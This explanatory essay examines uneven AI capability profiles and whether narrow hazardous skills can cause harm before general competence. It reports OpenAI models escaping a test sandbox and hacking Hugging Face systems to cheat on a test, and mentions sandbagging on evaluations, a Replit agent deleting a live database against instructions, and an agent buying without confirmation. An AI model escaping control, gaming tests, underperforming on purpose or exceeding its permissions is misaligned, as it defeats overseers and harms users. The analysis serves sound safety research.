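# Dangerous AI capabilities that arrive before general competence

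## What an uneven capability profile is and why it matters for safety

An AI system has an uneven capability profile when its pattern of strengths and weaknesses is unlike a human's. It may beat experts at something people take years to learn, then fail at a task most people find easy. Researchers often call this jaggedness. It matters for safety because some of the strengths are in hazardous fields such as hacking and virology. A system can reach expert level in these fields while it still plans badly, misreads situations or loses track of what it is doing in long tasks. People who study AI risk disagree about whether those weaknesses provide any protection.

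GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is one example of an uneven capability profile. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that experts who ran the model without its usual safeguards found it could exploit previously unknown software flaws to run arbitrary code in hardened web browsers, which few human specialists can do. The same announcement reports that the model scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which consists of multi-step professional workflows. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored only 5.2 points higher on Agents' Last Exam, as Rojas (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) listed simpler tasks that models available that February struggled with: counting the objects in a picture, reasoning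 about physical space, and recovering from basic errors partway through a long task.

A system's capability floor is the level it reaches across all tasks, including its weak ones. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) treats an AI system's generality as this kind of floor, with peaks of ability above it. Two systems with the same floor can have very different peaks. For example, one might excel at mathematics and the other at finding software vulnerabilities, while both are equally poor at planning a week's work.

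### Measuring unevenness

Percentage scores from different tests are not directly comparable. A score of 50% on a hard exam may be higher than nearly everyone else's, and OpenAI lists no human scores beside the figures above. Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, propose using human performance as a common scale. People's abilities are uneven too, so the comparison is with a group, either a representative sample of adults or a sample of experts. A system counts as uneven only where its profile differs from the group's.

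The method has three steps. For each task, subtract the human average μ from the system's score x and divide by the human standard deviation σ, which measures how widely people's scores vary:

z = (x − μ) / σ

A z of 2 means that the system performs two standard deviations above the human average. Next, clip extreme values at some limit, for instance 3 in either direction, so that one vastly superhuman result does not swamp the rest. Finally, take the standard deviation of the clipped scores across all N tasks. This is the jaggedness index J:

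J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

Here z̄ is the average of the clipped scores. J is 0 when a system is above or below people by the same amount on every task.

Morris and colleagues work through the calculation for two Google models on a mathematics competition (AIME 2025) and a set of visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1).

| Model | Test | Human average | Human standard deviation | Model's score | z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
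| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mathematics | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Visual puzzles | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Mathematics | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Visual puzzles | 64.2% | 22.8% | 75% | 0.47 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's mathematics score would put it in roughly the top 3% of the expert comparison group, while its puzzle score would put it in the bottom 16% of people. The two scores, 1.99 and −1.02, average about 0.49. Each lies about 1.50 from that average, so J is 1.50. With only two tasks, J is always half the distance between the scores. For Gemini 3 Pro, the average rises to 1.38 and J falls to 0.91. The newer model is better at both tests, and its profile is more even because it improved more on the puzzles.

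Morris and colleagues present these numbers as an illustration and do not endorse the two tests. Both models are out of date. By November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) listed a newer Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon. Leading systems also now show little weakness on the visual puzzles, and GPT-6 Astra scores 98.5% on them.

Full marks on the 15-question mathematics test give a z of 2.50, but full marks on the puzzles give only 1.57, because the average person already does fairly well on them. A system with perfect scores on both would therefore have a J of about 0.47 and look somewhat uneven, purely because the two tests have different maximum z-scores.

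J has larger gaps as a measure for safety. It does not depend on which tasks the peaks fall in, so a system that excels at virology can have the same J as one that excels at chess. Clipping removes information about how far a system exceeds human performance, which is needed to assess a hazardous peak. A J near 0 is also consistent with either a uniformly weak system or a uniformly superhuman one. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that a single number loses detail, recommend reporting the full profile alongside it, and leave the relationship between J and real-world risk to future research. The index provides a precise definition of unevenness, which the field lacked, but is much less useful as a gauge of danger.

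### From a skill to a harm

Much of the argument about uneven systems depends on the difference between a component skill and an end-to-end task. A component skill is one ability that a larger task needs, such as finding a flaw in software. An end-to-end task includes every step from goal to result.

ExploitBench tests a component skill, turning a known software flaw into a working attack, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it. Results for even a single skill can differ from one test to the next. OpenAI was concerned that the model's training data might have included some of the older flaws, so it built a second version from flaws of the previous three months, on which the model scored 39.0%. A cyber range tests whether a system can carry out an attack from start to finish on a simulated computer network. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built one called Zero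 Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a company network with no intentionally planted way in. Both of those models have now solved it with their cyber safeguards off.

Biology shows the same gap between knowing and doing. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that the model scored about 61% on a virology test where the expert baseline is 21.6%, but answering questions about laboratory work correctly is not the same as being able to do it.

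How much a component skill helps someone cause harm depends on what else that person has. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares this to a ladder whose rungs include expertise, money, materials, equipment and access. A state laboratory starts with many more rungs in place than a lone novice. An AI system can add some of the missing ones. For example, it can explain how to enrich uranium, but it cannot supply the centrifuges. On this account, a skill becomes a dangerous capability only when it materially weakens a barrier between a particular actor and a particular harm.

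Uplift is the usual term for how much better people do a task with AI than with the tools they already had. If a search engine and a textbook would have got someone just as far, the uplift is zero, however impressive the AI system's answers look. Uplift from the same model also varies between users. A novice may gain a great deal from help that an expert would not need, and still be unable to finish the task.

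### Three routes to harm

The consequences of an uneven profile depend on how the harm comes about. Bengio and colleagues separate malicious use from malfunctions, and among malfunctions they distinguish unreliable performance from loss of control. This gives three routes to harm: someone uses a system to cause it deliberately, a system causes an accident, or a system acts against the wishes of the people in charge of it.

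A person who deliberately misuses an AI system can direct it and do what it cannot, so a model that plans badly may still be dangerous if its operator plans well. The risk then depends on how strong the model's hazardous capability is and whether the operator's own abilities cover its gaps. For example, a model that plans badly but is skilled in one specialised hacking technique is likely to be more dangerous when used by an experienced hacker who is weak in that technique than by a teenager with no hacking experience.

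An uneven capability profile can itself cause accidents. People who see a system do something brilliant tend to assume it can also do easier things, and Morris and colleagues warn that users may therefore overestimate its weakest abilities and trust it too much. They also describe the "Golem Problem", named after the clay servant of Jewish legend, in which a system has superhuman ability in a narrow field but too little common sense to use it safely, so it pursues its given goal without anticipating the consequences. Its lack of common sense makes it more dangerous. A cautious user who knew the system's whole profile would be better able to avoid these accidents, but someone would have to measure that profile first.

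When a system acts against its operators' wishes, no willing human fills the gaps in its abilities, so a system that cannot plan or recover from its own mistakes should struggle to get far. Morris and colleagues suggest that a highly uneven system may pose less of this risk than one with even capabilities, because it would still depend on people.

An incident in July 2026 complicates that reassurance. OpenAI disclosed that, during an internal test of hacking ability, several of its models escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. CSIS treats the episode as a case of a dangerous capability combined with misbehaviour. Hacking is an unusual peak because it is the skill that defeats the barriers people build around a system. But the models also had to carry out many steps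 in sequence, so the incident does not show that a peak can do such damage on its own.

### Elicitation and capability thresholds

Any claim that a system cannot do something depends on how hard testers tried to make it succeed. Elicitation is the use of prompting, tools and computation to bring out a model's abilities. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive games that people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it, every leading system that the foundation tested scored below 1%, as R&D World reported. GPT-6 Astra later scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one call to the next. Both the model and the adapter were new, so these two scores alone cannot show how much each contributed. They do show that an apparently basic weakness can disappear from one generation of systems to the next, and that a low score is evidence about a model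 in a particular setup.

Developers have to act on such evidence before they know how a model will behave in the world. Their main tool is the capability threshold, a level of ability in one hazardous field at which a developer commits to extra safeguards. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) assesses three fields separately: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

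OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) sets out two ways for a model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. The first is to find flaws unknown to the software's makers and build working attacks on them, at all levels of severity, in many well-defended real-world systems and without human help. The second is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. The first requires a narrow set of component skills, while the second requires completing a task from start to finish. Neither requires competence outside hacking, so a model that is weak in other areas could in principle qualify.

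The threshold had practical effects in August 2026, when OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in GPT-6 Astra, which was still in development. It paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model's actions for risky behaviour during training, testing and everyday use. Before the release, OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient but restricted access to the most advanced hacking abilities. The version available to most people refuses, for example, to write a demonstration attack for a software flaw. Tests run with the safeguards removed therefore measure the model's abilities, not what a member of the public can get out of it.

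### The dispute

Thresholds of this kind are based on the assumption that one very strong capability can justify alarm regardless of the system's other abilities. People dispute this assumption, and much of the disagreement is about whether the abilities an uneven system lacks make the ones it has less dangerous.

One view is that narrow skills will cause the first large harms, because a single hazardous ability at or above expert level is enough once human operators or ordinary software supply the other skills needed. An opposing view is that gaps in competence keep uneven systems safe, because serious harm takes many different steps, and a system that fails at some of them will stall or need help that few people can give. A third view is that hazardous skills rise with general capability, so a system's overall level is a better guide to its risks than the shape of its profile.

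## The view that narrow skills will cause the first large harms

Many warnings about AI concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a future system that could do almost everything people can. People who hold the narrow-skills view think this focus distracts from dangers that could arrive much sooner. *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, an essay in the AI policy publication Transformer, makes the claim most directly. The essay argues that if AI keeps improving unevenly, the first risks to society as a whole will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else.

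On this view, an expert who wants to develop a new biological weapon needs only a model with strong biological skills. AI does not need general intelligence to enable damaging cyberattacks at scale or to help a non-expert build a dirty bomb, which spreads radioactive material. The essay compares such systems to a toddler with a gun. It suggests that people overlook them because AGI has no agreed definition and sounds remote, so those who doubt it is coming often dismiss catastrophic AI risk altogether. Narrow skills would still give them reason to worry even if they were right about AGI.

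### The argument in steps

The argument starts from the observation that AI abilities improve at different rates. *When human level is the wrong threshold for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that, as a result, when AI first reaches human level in every skill a task requires, it will probably be far above human level in a few of them. It will probably also still be below human level in many skills the task does not require.

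A harmful task requires only some abilities. According to the same post, an AI system's inability to do something is reassuring only if the threat depends on that ability. A system that miscounts the objects in a photograph may still write a working attack on a web browser. CSIS applies a test of whether a skill brings a particular harm within a particular actor's reach, and a system can meet that test without general ability.

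A system may even outperform people at a task while lacking a skill that they need for it. The forum post suggests that when a chess program first beat the best grandmasters, the grandmasters probably still had better intuition, but the program made up for this with its ability to search through possible moves. Go programs that could beat the best human players turned out to have a weakness that intermediate players could exploit once they knew about it. A hazardous system might also have weaknesses that defenders could exploit, but defenders would have to find them first, and the Go programs were already beating champions by the time anyone found theirs.

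People can supply some of the abilities the system lacks, so it needs even fewer of its own. On this view, serious harm could come well before general intelligence. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, reach the same conclusion for cybersecurity, biology and persuasion. They list eight definitions of AGI, from doing most economically valuable work to transforming the economy, and hold that dangerous capabilities may arrive before AGI under any of them. They add that such capabilities can matter before AI is widely used, so forecasts of its economic effects are a poor guide to when the danger begins.

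The review synthesises other people's work, and language models drafted most of its text under the researchers' direction. Its main support for this point is that several leading developers already set thresholds for individual hazardous fields. These thresholds are good evidence that developers take the possibility seriously, but weaker evidence that they are right to do so.

### How much earlier?

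A little notation shows how much of this argument is logic and how much depends on facts about AI. Let tᵢ be the date on which AI systems become good enough at ability i. Let H be the set of abilities that a harmful task requires, P the abilities that people or ordinary software can supply, and G the much larger set that general competence requires. Then:

T(harm) = the latest tᵢ among abilities in H but not in P

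T(general) = the latest tᵢ among abilities in G

Suppose a harmful task requires three abilities, which AI systems acquire in years 1, 3 and 8. General competence also requires a fourth, which arrives in year 10. If a person can supply the ability due in year 8, the task becomes feasible in year 3, seven years before general competence. If all four abilities instead arrive between years 9 and 10, the task becomes feasible at most a year before general competence.

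If general competence includes every ability needed to cause a given harm, then almost by definition the harm cannot become feasible later than general competence. The size of the gap between them is an empirical question. It depends on how far apart the abilities arrive and whether people can supply the ones that AI systems still lack.

Even the logical part of the argument assumes that the harmful task does not demand more of any ability than general competence does. Some tasks might demand more. If a new weapon required biological skill far beyond that of any human expert, a system could match people at everything before it could design that weapon. The argument is therefore strongest for harms that human experts can already cause, where AI would make the expertise cheaper or more widely available.

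The argument also shows only that harm is feasible, which is a weaker claim than Transformer's prediction that the first large harms *will* come from narrow skills. For a catastrophe to follow, someone must want to cause it, have access to a capable system and get past the defences.

### A drug-design model that proposed toxic molecules

The clearest historical case involves a system with no general competence. Fabio Urbina and colleagues described it in a 2022 paper, which Ekins reproduces in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*. Urbina and Ekins work at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that uses AI to look for new medicines. The organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological threats invited the company to speak about how such technology could be misused. Urbina and colleagues wrote that they had never considered this before.

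The company's software, MegaSyn, generates new molecules and scores them by their predicted effects in the body. It normally rewards a useful medical effect and penalises toxicity. For the experiment, the team made it reward toxicity as well. In less than six hours, it generated 40,000 molecules that met the team's scoring threshold. They included known chemical weapons and new molecules that the software predicted would be more toxic than any publicly known agent. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the software ran on a 2015 Mac.

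MegaSyn could not plan a project or hold a conversation, but neither ability was necessary because people chose the goal, changed the scoring and interpreted the results. The case therefore supports the claim that an AI system can have a hazardous component skill without general competence.

It does not show that the skill leads to harm. The team decided not to narrow down the list or test any of the molecules, so the toxicity of the new ones remains a prediction. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of cancer drug design, identifies the finding as how easily people could redirect a medical tool, and notes that this does not depend on whether the particular molecules are toxic. But the tool was easy to redirect for a company that had built it and had already published models for predicting toxicity. A novice might have found it much harder.

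A design is also far from a working weapon. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly shown that what seems possible in theory may fail in practice. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, objected that the world already has plenty of chemical warfare agents, and called the fear of AI inventing more unreasonable. This objection is good if making and delivering a weapon is the hard part, because a longer list of candidates would then help little. Elana Fertig, a computational scientist at Johns Hopkins, thought that generating so many candidates so quickly could still speed up weapons development. The experiment cannot settle that disagreement because it produced only a list of candidates.

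### What 272 experts said about dangerous capabilities

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent survey of expert opinion on these risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025 and covered 24 risks. For each risk in their areas of expertise, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, catastrophic, covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

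The experts considered two scenarios. In one, companies and governments carry on as they are. In the other, they also make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These are the average probabilities of catastrophe by 2030 for the three risks closest to this dispute:

| Risk | Current practices | With practical mitigations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
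| Weapons and cyberattacks using AI | 21.0% | 12% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | About 17% | 9% |

Dangerous capabilities had the highest figure of all 24 risks under current practices. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported the two 12% figures as one risk and "another", which might lead readers to add them. The categories overlap, since an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could fall under both. Saeri and colleagues did not estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe.

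These numbers give the narrow-skills view less support than they seem to, because the study did not measure whether experts expected catastrophe before general intelligence. An expert who expected AGI in 2028 and one who expected a disaster caused by a specialised hacking model could both have answered 20%. The definition of dangerous capabilities is also broad. It includes hacking and weapons development, but also deception, political strategy, AI development and self-replication, and it covers harm from misaligned systems as well as misuse.

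The experts' written comments show that they pictured the risks differently. One warned of massive risks if specialised AI, particularly biology models, advances. This is almost exactly the narrow-skills view. Another wrote that dangerous capabilities emerge as AI systems grow in scale, which fits better with the idea that danger follows general capability.

The probabilities call for caution, partly because only 120 of the 272 experts claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, though for a much more extreme catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths. At least one participant also seems to have misread the scale, since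 they commented on cyberattacks as if $20 billion a year were catastrophic, which is a fifth of the study's threshold. However, the experts gave their final answers in November 2025, before the 2026 advances in hacking. The study is good evidence that many specialists take near-term catastrophe seriously, but it does not show what kind of system they expect to cause it.

### Risks that may require broader ability

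Some people who hold this view make an exception for loss of control. Transformer accepts that this risk depends on AGI and applies its argument mainly to people who use AI to do harm. The exception makes sense, because narrow skills are much less likely to cause large harms without someone willing to use them that way.

Others would make a narrower exception. *When human level is the wrong threshold for AI* suggests that a system might be able to coerce people once it could carry out cyberattacks on its own, and considers this easier to achieve than AGI. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, also argue that a system that is widely deployed or connected to important decisions can be hard to control without surpassing people in every field. The escape of OpenAI's models from a test environment in July 2026 is some evidence for this, since the models' abilities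 were still uneven, but the escape was brief and fell far short of a lasting loss of control.

Sienicki and Sienicki accept that people could do severe harm with systems that have little autonomy, but they argue that extinction needs a separate argument, because people live in many different places and some could adapt even to an unprecedented disaster. Anyone predicting extinction would have to explain why intervention, survival and recovery would all fail. The narrow-skills argument includes no such explanation, and its claim about the first large harms does not need one.

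### What the view predicts

If the narrow-skills view is right, an AI system that still fails at ordinary professional work could make a catastrophe possible. People who think the gaps in such a system's abilities keep it safe would disagree.

The view also implies that hazards should arrive field by field, perhaps years apart, and that two systems with the same general capability score could differ greatly in how dangerous they are. A specialised biology model, for example, might be hazardous while scoring close to zero on most other tests. People who think danger follows general capability would expect such cases to be rare. *When discussing AI risks, talk about capabilities, not intelligence*, a LessWrong post, combines parts of both positions. It argues that AI could pose catastrophic risks without some aspects of intelligence, but also that planning, deception and scientific research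 are likely to improve together as systems grow. If they do, the gap between T(harm) and T(general) may be short.

The prediction that narrow skills will cause the *first* large harms could fail because general abilities are also improving quickly. Good defences or luck might prevent a catastrophe until AI can do nearly everything, even if a single hazardous skill could have caused one years earlier.

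The leading models of late 2026 are also hard to fit into the prediction. GPT-6 Astra is uneven, but it excels at hacking, visual puzzles and unfamiliar games, so its strengths extend beyond one dangerous area. If a model like it contributed to a catastrophe, people on both sides could claim to have been right. Investigators would need to determine which of its abilities the attack used, and whether a model with the same dangerous skill but much weaker general abilities would have been enough.

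## The view that missing competence keeps uneven systems safe

A harmful task may require only a few abilities, but a system usually needs every one of them. A plan fails if any essential step fails, so one serious weakness can outweigh several strengths. Morris and colleagues observe that complex catastrophic acts, such as planning a biological attack, rarely rely on a single narrow skill. They also think a system probably needs some minimum memory or planning ability to have much impact, however good it is at mathematics.

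Weaknesses may also protect people indirectly. Anyone who uses an unreliable system for something important has to check its work, and each check is a chance to notice a problem and stop it. Morris and colleagues think a highly uneven specialist "arguably" poses less risk of loss of control, partly because the people it depends on would probably also watch it more closely. Morris and colleagues offer no measurements and call for research on the question.

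### The inability argument

In 2024, researchers turned this intuition into a formal argument that developers could use in a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. Companies in industries such as nuclear energy and aviation already write them.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, compare an AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant who cannot walk yet. This corresponds to an inability argument, that the system could not cause the harm even if its developer removed every restriction. The diamond may also be safe because the robber is in jail, which corresponds to a control argument, that restrictions such as monitoring or isolation prevent the harm.

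To make an inability argument, a developer has to do four things:

1. Name the harm and list the strategies by which the system, or someone using it, could cause it.
2. For each strategy, find a safe test task that the system must be able to do if the strategy is to work. Researchers call this a proxy task.
3. Show that the system fails the proxy tasks even after training on human demonstrations of them, and that this training would have revealed the ability if the system had it.
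4. Show that the system will keep failing for as long as it is in use, with a margin for later improvements.

The underlying condition is:

for every strategy s, there is a task t that s requires and the system cannot do

A gap in a system's abilities blocks only the strategies that depend on the missing ability. For example, a system that is bad at persuasion might be unable to talk an employee into handing over a company's secrets, but it could still steal them through a flaw in the company's network. The developer therefore has to find a gap in every plan that could cause harm. Clymer and colleagues accept that testers will miss some strategies, so they say developers must also argue that their testers are roughly as good at finding strategies as users and the system itself. If the threat is misuse, a gap blocks a plan only if the operator cannot fill it.

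### A worked case for hacking

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies the argument to cyberattacks. In one scenario, a person with technical skills but no security expertise uses an AI system to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer has to show that the system cannot raise this person's performance to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

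The proxy tasks are hacking puzzles that require retrieving a hidden string of text from a target system. To interpret the scores, testers need to know how well novices and apprentices do on the same puzzles with only internet search. They also need to try hard to make the system succeed. When the concern is the most sophisticated attackers, this means giving the system tools, training it on relevant examples and refining the setup until further effort brings little improvement.

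Goemans and colleagues list several ways the argument could still fail. Commercial pressure might lead testers to choose tasks that the system does badly. A government might have a private collection of software flaws and use it to train the system better than the testers could. The system might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, a 2025 paper with a checklist of such failures, adds that the argument is circular if the designers of a test assumed from the start that AI systems lack the ability in question.

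Entirely new kinds of attack are harder still, because nobody can list the strategies in advance. For these, the template relies on monitoring after release and a plan to take the system offline quickly. Even this model inability argument therefore depends on other safeguards.

Goemans and colleagues recommend testing, at a minimum, the least sophisticated harmful scenarios, reasoning that a system that cannot help with those is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring the safety margin with easier versions of a dangerous task. Both methods work best if AI systems find the same tasks difficult as people do. An uneven system might be unable to coach a novice through a simple attack but still give an expert the one exploit they were missing, so its failure on easy tasks is weaker evidence of safety than a person's failure would be.

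### How developers have used the argument since

Goemans and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers largely relied on inability arguments, stated or unstated. Since then, leading developers have found it harder to show that their models lack dangerous abilities.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, called ASL-3. These were meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* explains that the company applied the safeguards without being sure the model needed them. Anthropic reported that Opus 4 had done clearly better than an earlier model on some proxy tasks, but this did not settle whether it could give that much help. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic told TIME, in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at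 Anthropic*, that the company was not claiming to know the model was risky, only that "we can't rule it out".

A similar difficulty arose in February 2026 over a different ability, automating AI research. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the relevant threshold, though its *Responsible Scaling Policy* page includes a caveat about how confidently the company could rule out that the model had reached it. METR, an evaluation organisation, examined the evidence in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of the autonomy tests that they could no longer show what it was unable to do. Anthropic therefore based its judgment mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff about whether the model could do a junior researcher's job.

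That is much weaker evidence than a failed proxy task. Anthropic could no longer point to many component skills that the model lacked, so it relied on the model's inability to do a whole job. It also supported its case with a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might act harmfully on its own initiative, partly to avoid relying on "difficult and subjective" judgments of capability. Anthropic judged that risk to be very low but not negligible.

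OpenAI followed the same pattern in August 2026, when it tightened security around GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out Critical hacking ability. Clymer and colleagues had expected developers to move from arguing that a system is unable to cause harm to arguing that control measures would stop it as systems improved. But control arguments also depend on weaknesses, since a system must be unable to defeat the restrictions. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) predicts that both arguments will eventually fail for sufficiently advanced systems, leaving developers to show that a system would not cause harm even though it could.

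### Reliability and the normal-technology case

The argument from supervision requires only that a system fail often enough for people to keep watching it, not that it be completely unable to do something. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, provide much of the support for this argument. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, predicts that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did.

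One reason Narayanan and Kapoor give is that organisations expect a system to work reliably where mistakes do little harm before they let it make important decisions. If someone asked a robot to get paperclips as quickly as possible and it tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important. Narayanan and Kapoor also point to self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how quickly companies could learn from driving on real roads.

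Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to measure reliability separately from ability. They tested 15 models on general assistant tasks and simulated customer service, and ran each task several times. One of their 12 measures is outcome consistency, where pₜ is the share of attempts at task t that succeed and T is the number of tasks:

C = (1/T) × Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

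A system scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and only 0.36 if it succeeds on four attempts out of five.

In their research summary *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reported that outcome consistency ranged from 30% to 75% across the models. If every task had the same success rate, 75% consistency would mean that about one attempt in 15 turned out differently from the rest. Rewording the instructions also made performance substantially worse. On one of the two benchmarks, most models' stated confidence was no better than chance at separating their right answers from their wrong ones. Overall, reliability improved only modestly over about two years, while accuracy rose substantially.

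Rabanser and colleagues think that AI systems need to be right 99.9% to 99.999% of the time before they can safely work alone on high-stakes tasks. They think each tenfold reduction in failures will be about as hard as the last, so they do not expect perfect reliability in three years, although they acknowledge that the recent trend would reach it by then if it continued in a straight line. They ran their tests before the leading models of late 2026 came out, so the results are better evidence that reliability can lag behind ability than of how large the gap is now.

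How much protection unreliability provides depends on the consequences of failure. It is a serious handicap for a system acting secretly against its developer, which may get caught after one mistake, but it may barely hinder a criminal who can discard failed attempts and try again. Kapoor and Narayanan write in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that an attacker does not have to go through the slow process by which organisations adopt new technology. Their case on misuse therefore depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders and on how well society prepares, not on slow adoption.

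Unreliable systems do not always get the supervision they need, either. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Neither case was catastrophic, but both times people had given a system the power to do damage before it was reliable enough. *AI as Normal Technology* itself warns that people who must approve every action may end up doing so without really checking, and favours audits, monitoring and automatic shut-offs. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to the essay, disputes both that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control alone will make it safe.

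### Lower risk today and lasting protection

People often confuse the claim that gaps in competence lower the risk from today's AI systems with the claim that people can rely on those gaps to keep them safe. Good tests of current models could establish the first claim. The second also requires the gaps to persist despite better tools, skilled operators and the next generation of models, or at least requires someone to notice in time when they close. Clymer and colleagues rated inability arguments as potentially strong evidence but poor at scaling to more powerful systems. They thought that any system able to automate half of all cognitive work, weighted by economic value, would probably have some dangerous abilities too.

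Narayanan's work on reliability supports the first claim, but he rejects the second for one important case, the ability of models to escape their developers' control and copy themselves. He discussed this with Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation that Asterisk magazine published in April 2025. Cotra considered these abilities important to safety. Narayanan replied that people should assume every model will have them, and that "safety shouldn't rely on that being difficult".

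This was partly a cautious assumption, but Narayanan also thought that relying on such barriers makes society fragile. If a barrier holds until a very capable model gets past it, people first face the problem in its most dangerous form. When weak models spread earlier, people can build defences and strengthen them as models improve. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* similarly argues that many of the limits on AI's power are, and should be, outside the systems themselves. Narayanan's relaxed view of catastrophe therefore doesn't depend on models remaining incompetent.

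Cotra doubted that defenders would keep up, particularly if powerful AI systems worked together against human control. She also questioned how long AI systems would remain unreliable. She thought their unreliability might come from one or two missing abilities, such as noticing and correcting mistakes or learning from little data. If AI systems reached human level in those, many of their other failures might disappear quickly. Narayanan still expected slow progress but agreed that it was not logically necessary.

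Developers also have strong commercial reasons to close these gaps, because customers want systems that can work without constant checking. The weaknesses that offer the most protection are therefore among those that companies are trying hardest to remove. OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment only 15 months after the conversation, so it would have been a mistake to rely on uneven models being unable to escape.

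## The view that danger follows general capability

Breaking into a company's network or preparing a biological attack takes reasoning, planning, knowledge of the field and often programming. People who hold the third view therefore expect AI systems to become dangerous roughly as they become competent overall. They think a system that is strong in one narrow skill but weak in most others can do little harm.

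This view has much in common with the view that gaps in competence keep uneven systems safe, but it is less reassuring. Almost every harmful plan requires abilities that uneven systems lack, such as planning and recovering from mistakes. A system that acquired them could become dangerous in several fields at about the same time, and a developer that had relied on its weaknesses for safety would lose that protection in all of them.

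People who hold the third view disagree with the narrow-skills view about the length of the gap between T(harm), the date a harmful task becomes feasible, and T(general), the date AI becomes generally competent. They expect a short gap because they think the last missing ability will usually be a general one. This argument looks weakest for misuse, because many people plan well and could supply that ability themselves.

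### A rising floor as a leading indicator

Leading developers use their safety frameworks to look for dangerous peaks in capability, such as the ability to help with biological weapons. Morris and colleagues propose tracking the capability floor too, because they expect such peaks to become more likely as the floor rises. They describe a higher floor as "more fertile ground" for specialised capabilities. For example, a system that already programs and reasons well may need little extra training to become good at hacking. They add that if the floor is rising and becoming more even, the system may be developing the robust intelligence needed for complex plans.

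General ability might help a model develop a dangerous capability but not be needed to use it, because an operator could make up for the model's remaining weaknesses. Improvement in the model's weakest areas would then be a useful warning, even though the remaining weaknesses would not protect anyone.

Morris and colleagues doubt the impact of uneven systems only when the systems' weakest abilities are at the level they call "Emerging", roughly that of an unskilled person. They say only that such systems are "less likely" to have major effects, and they offer no test of the claim. They also warn that a forecaster who watched only the weakest abilities could be surprised by a sudden peak in another ability, and they think very uneven systems might transform society long before AGI.

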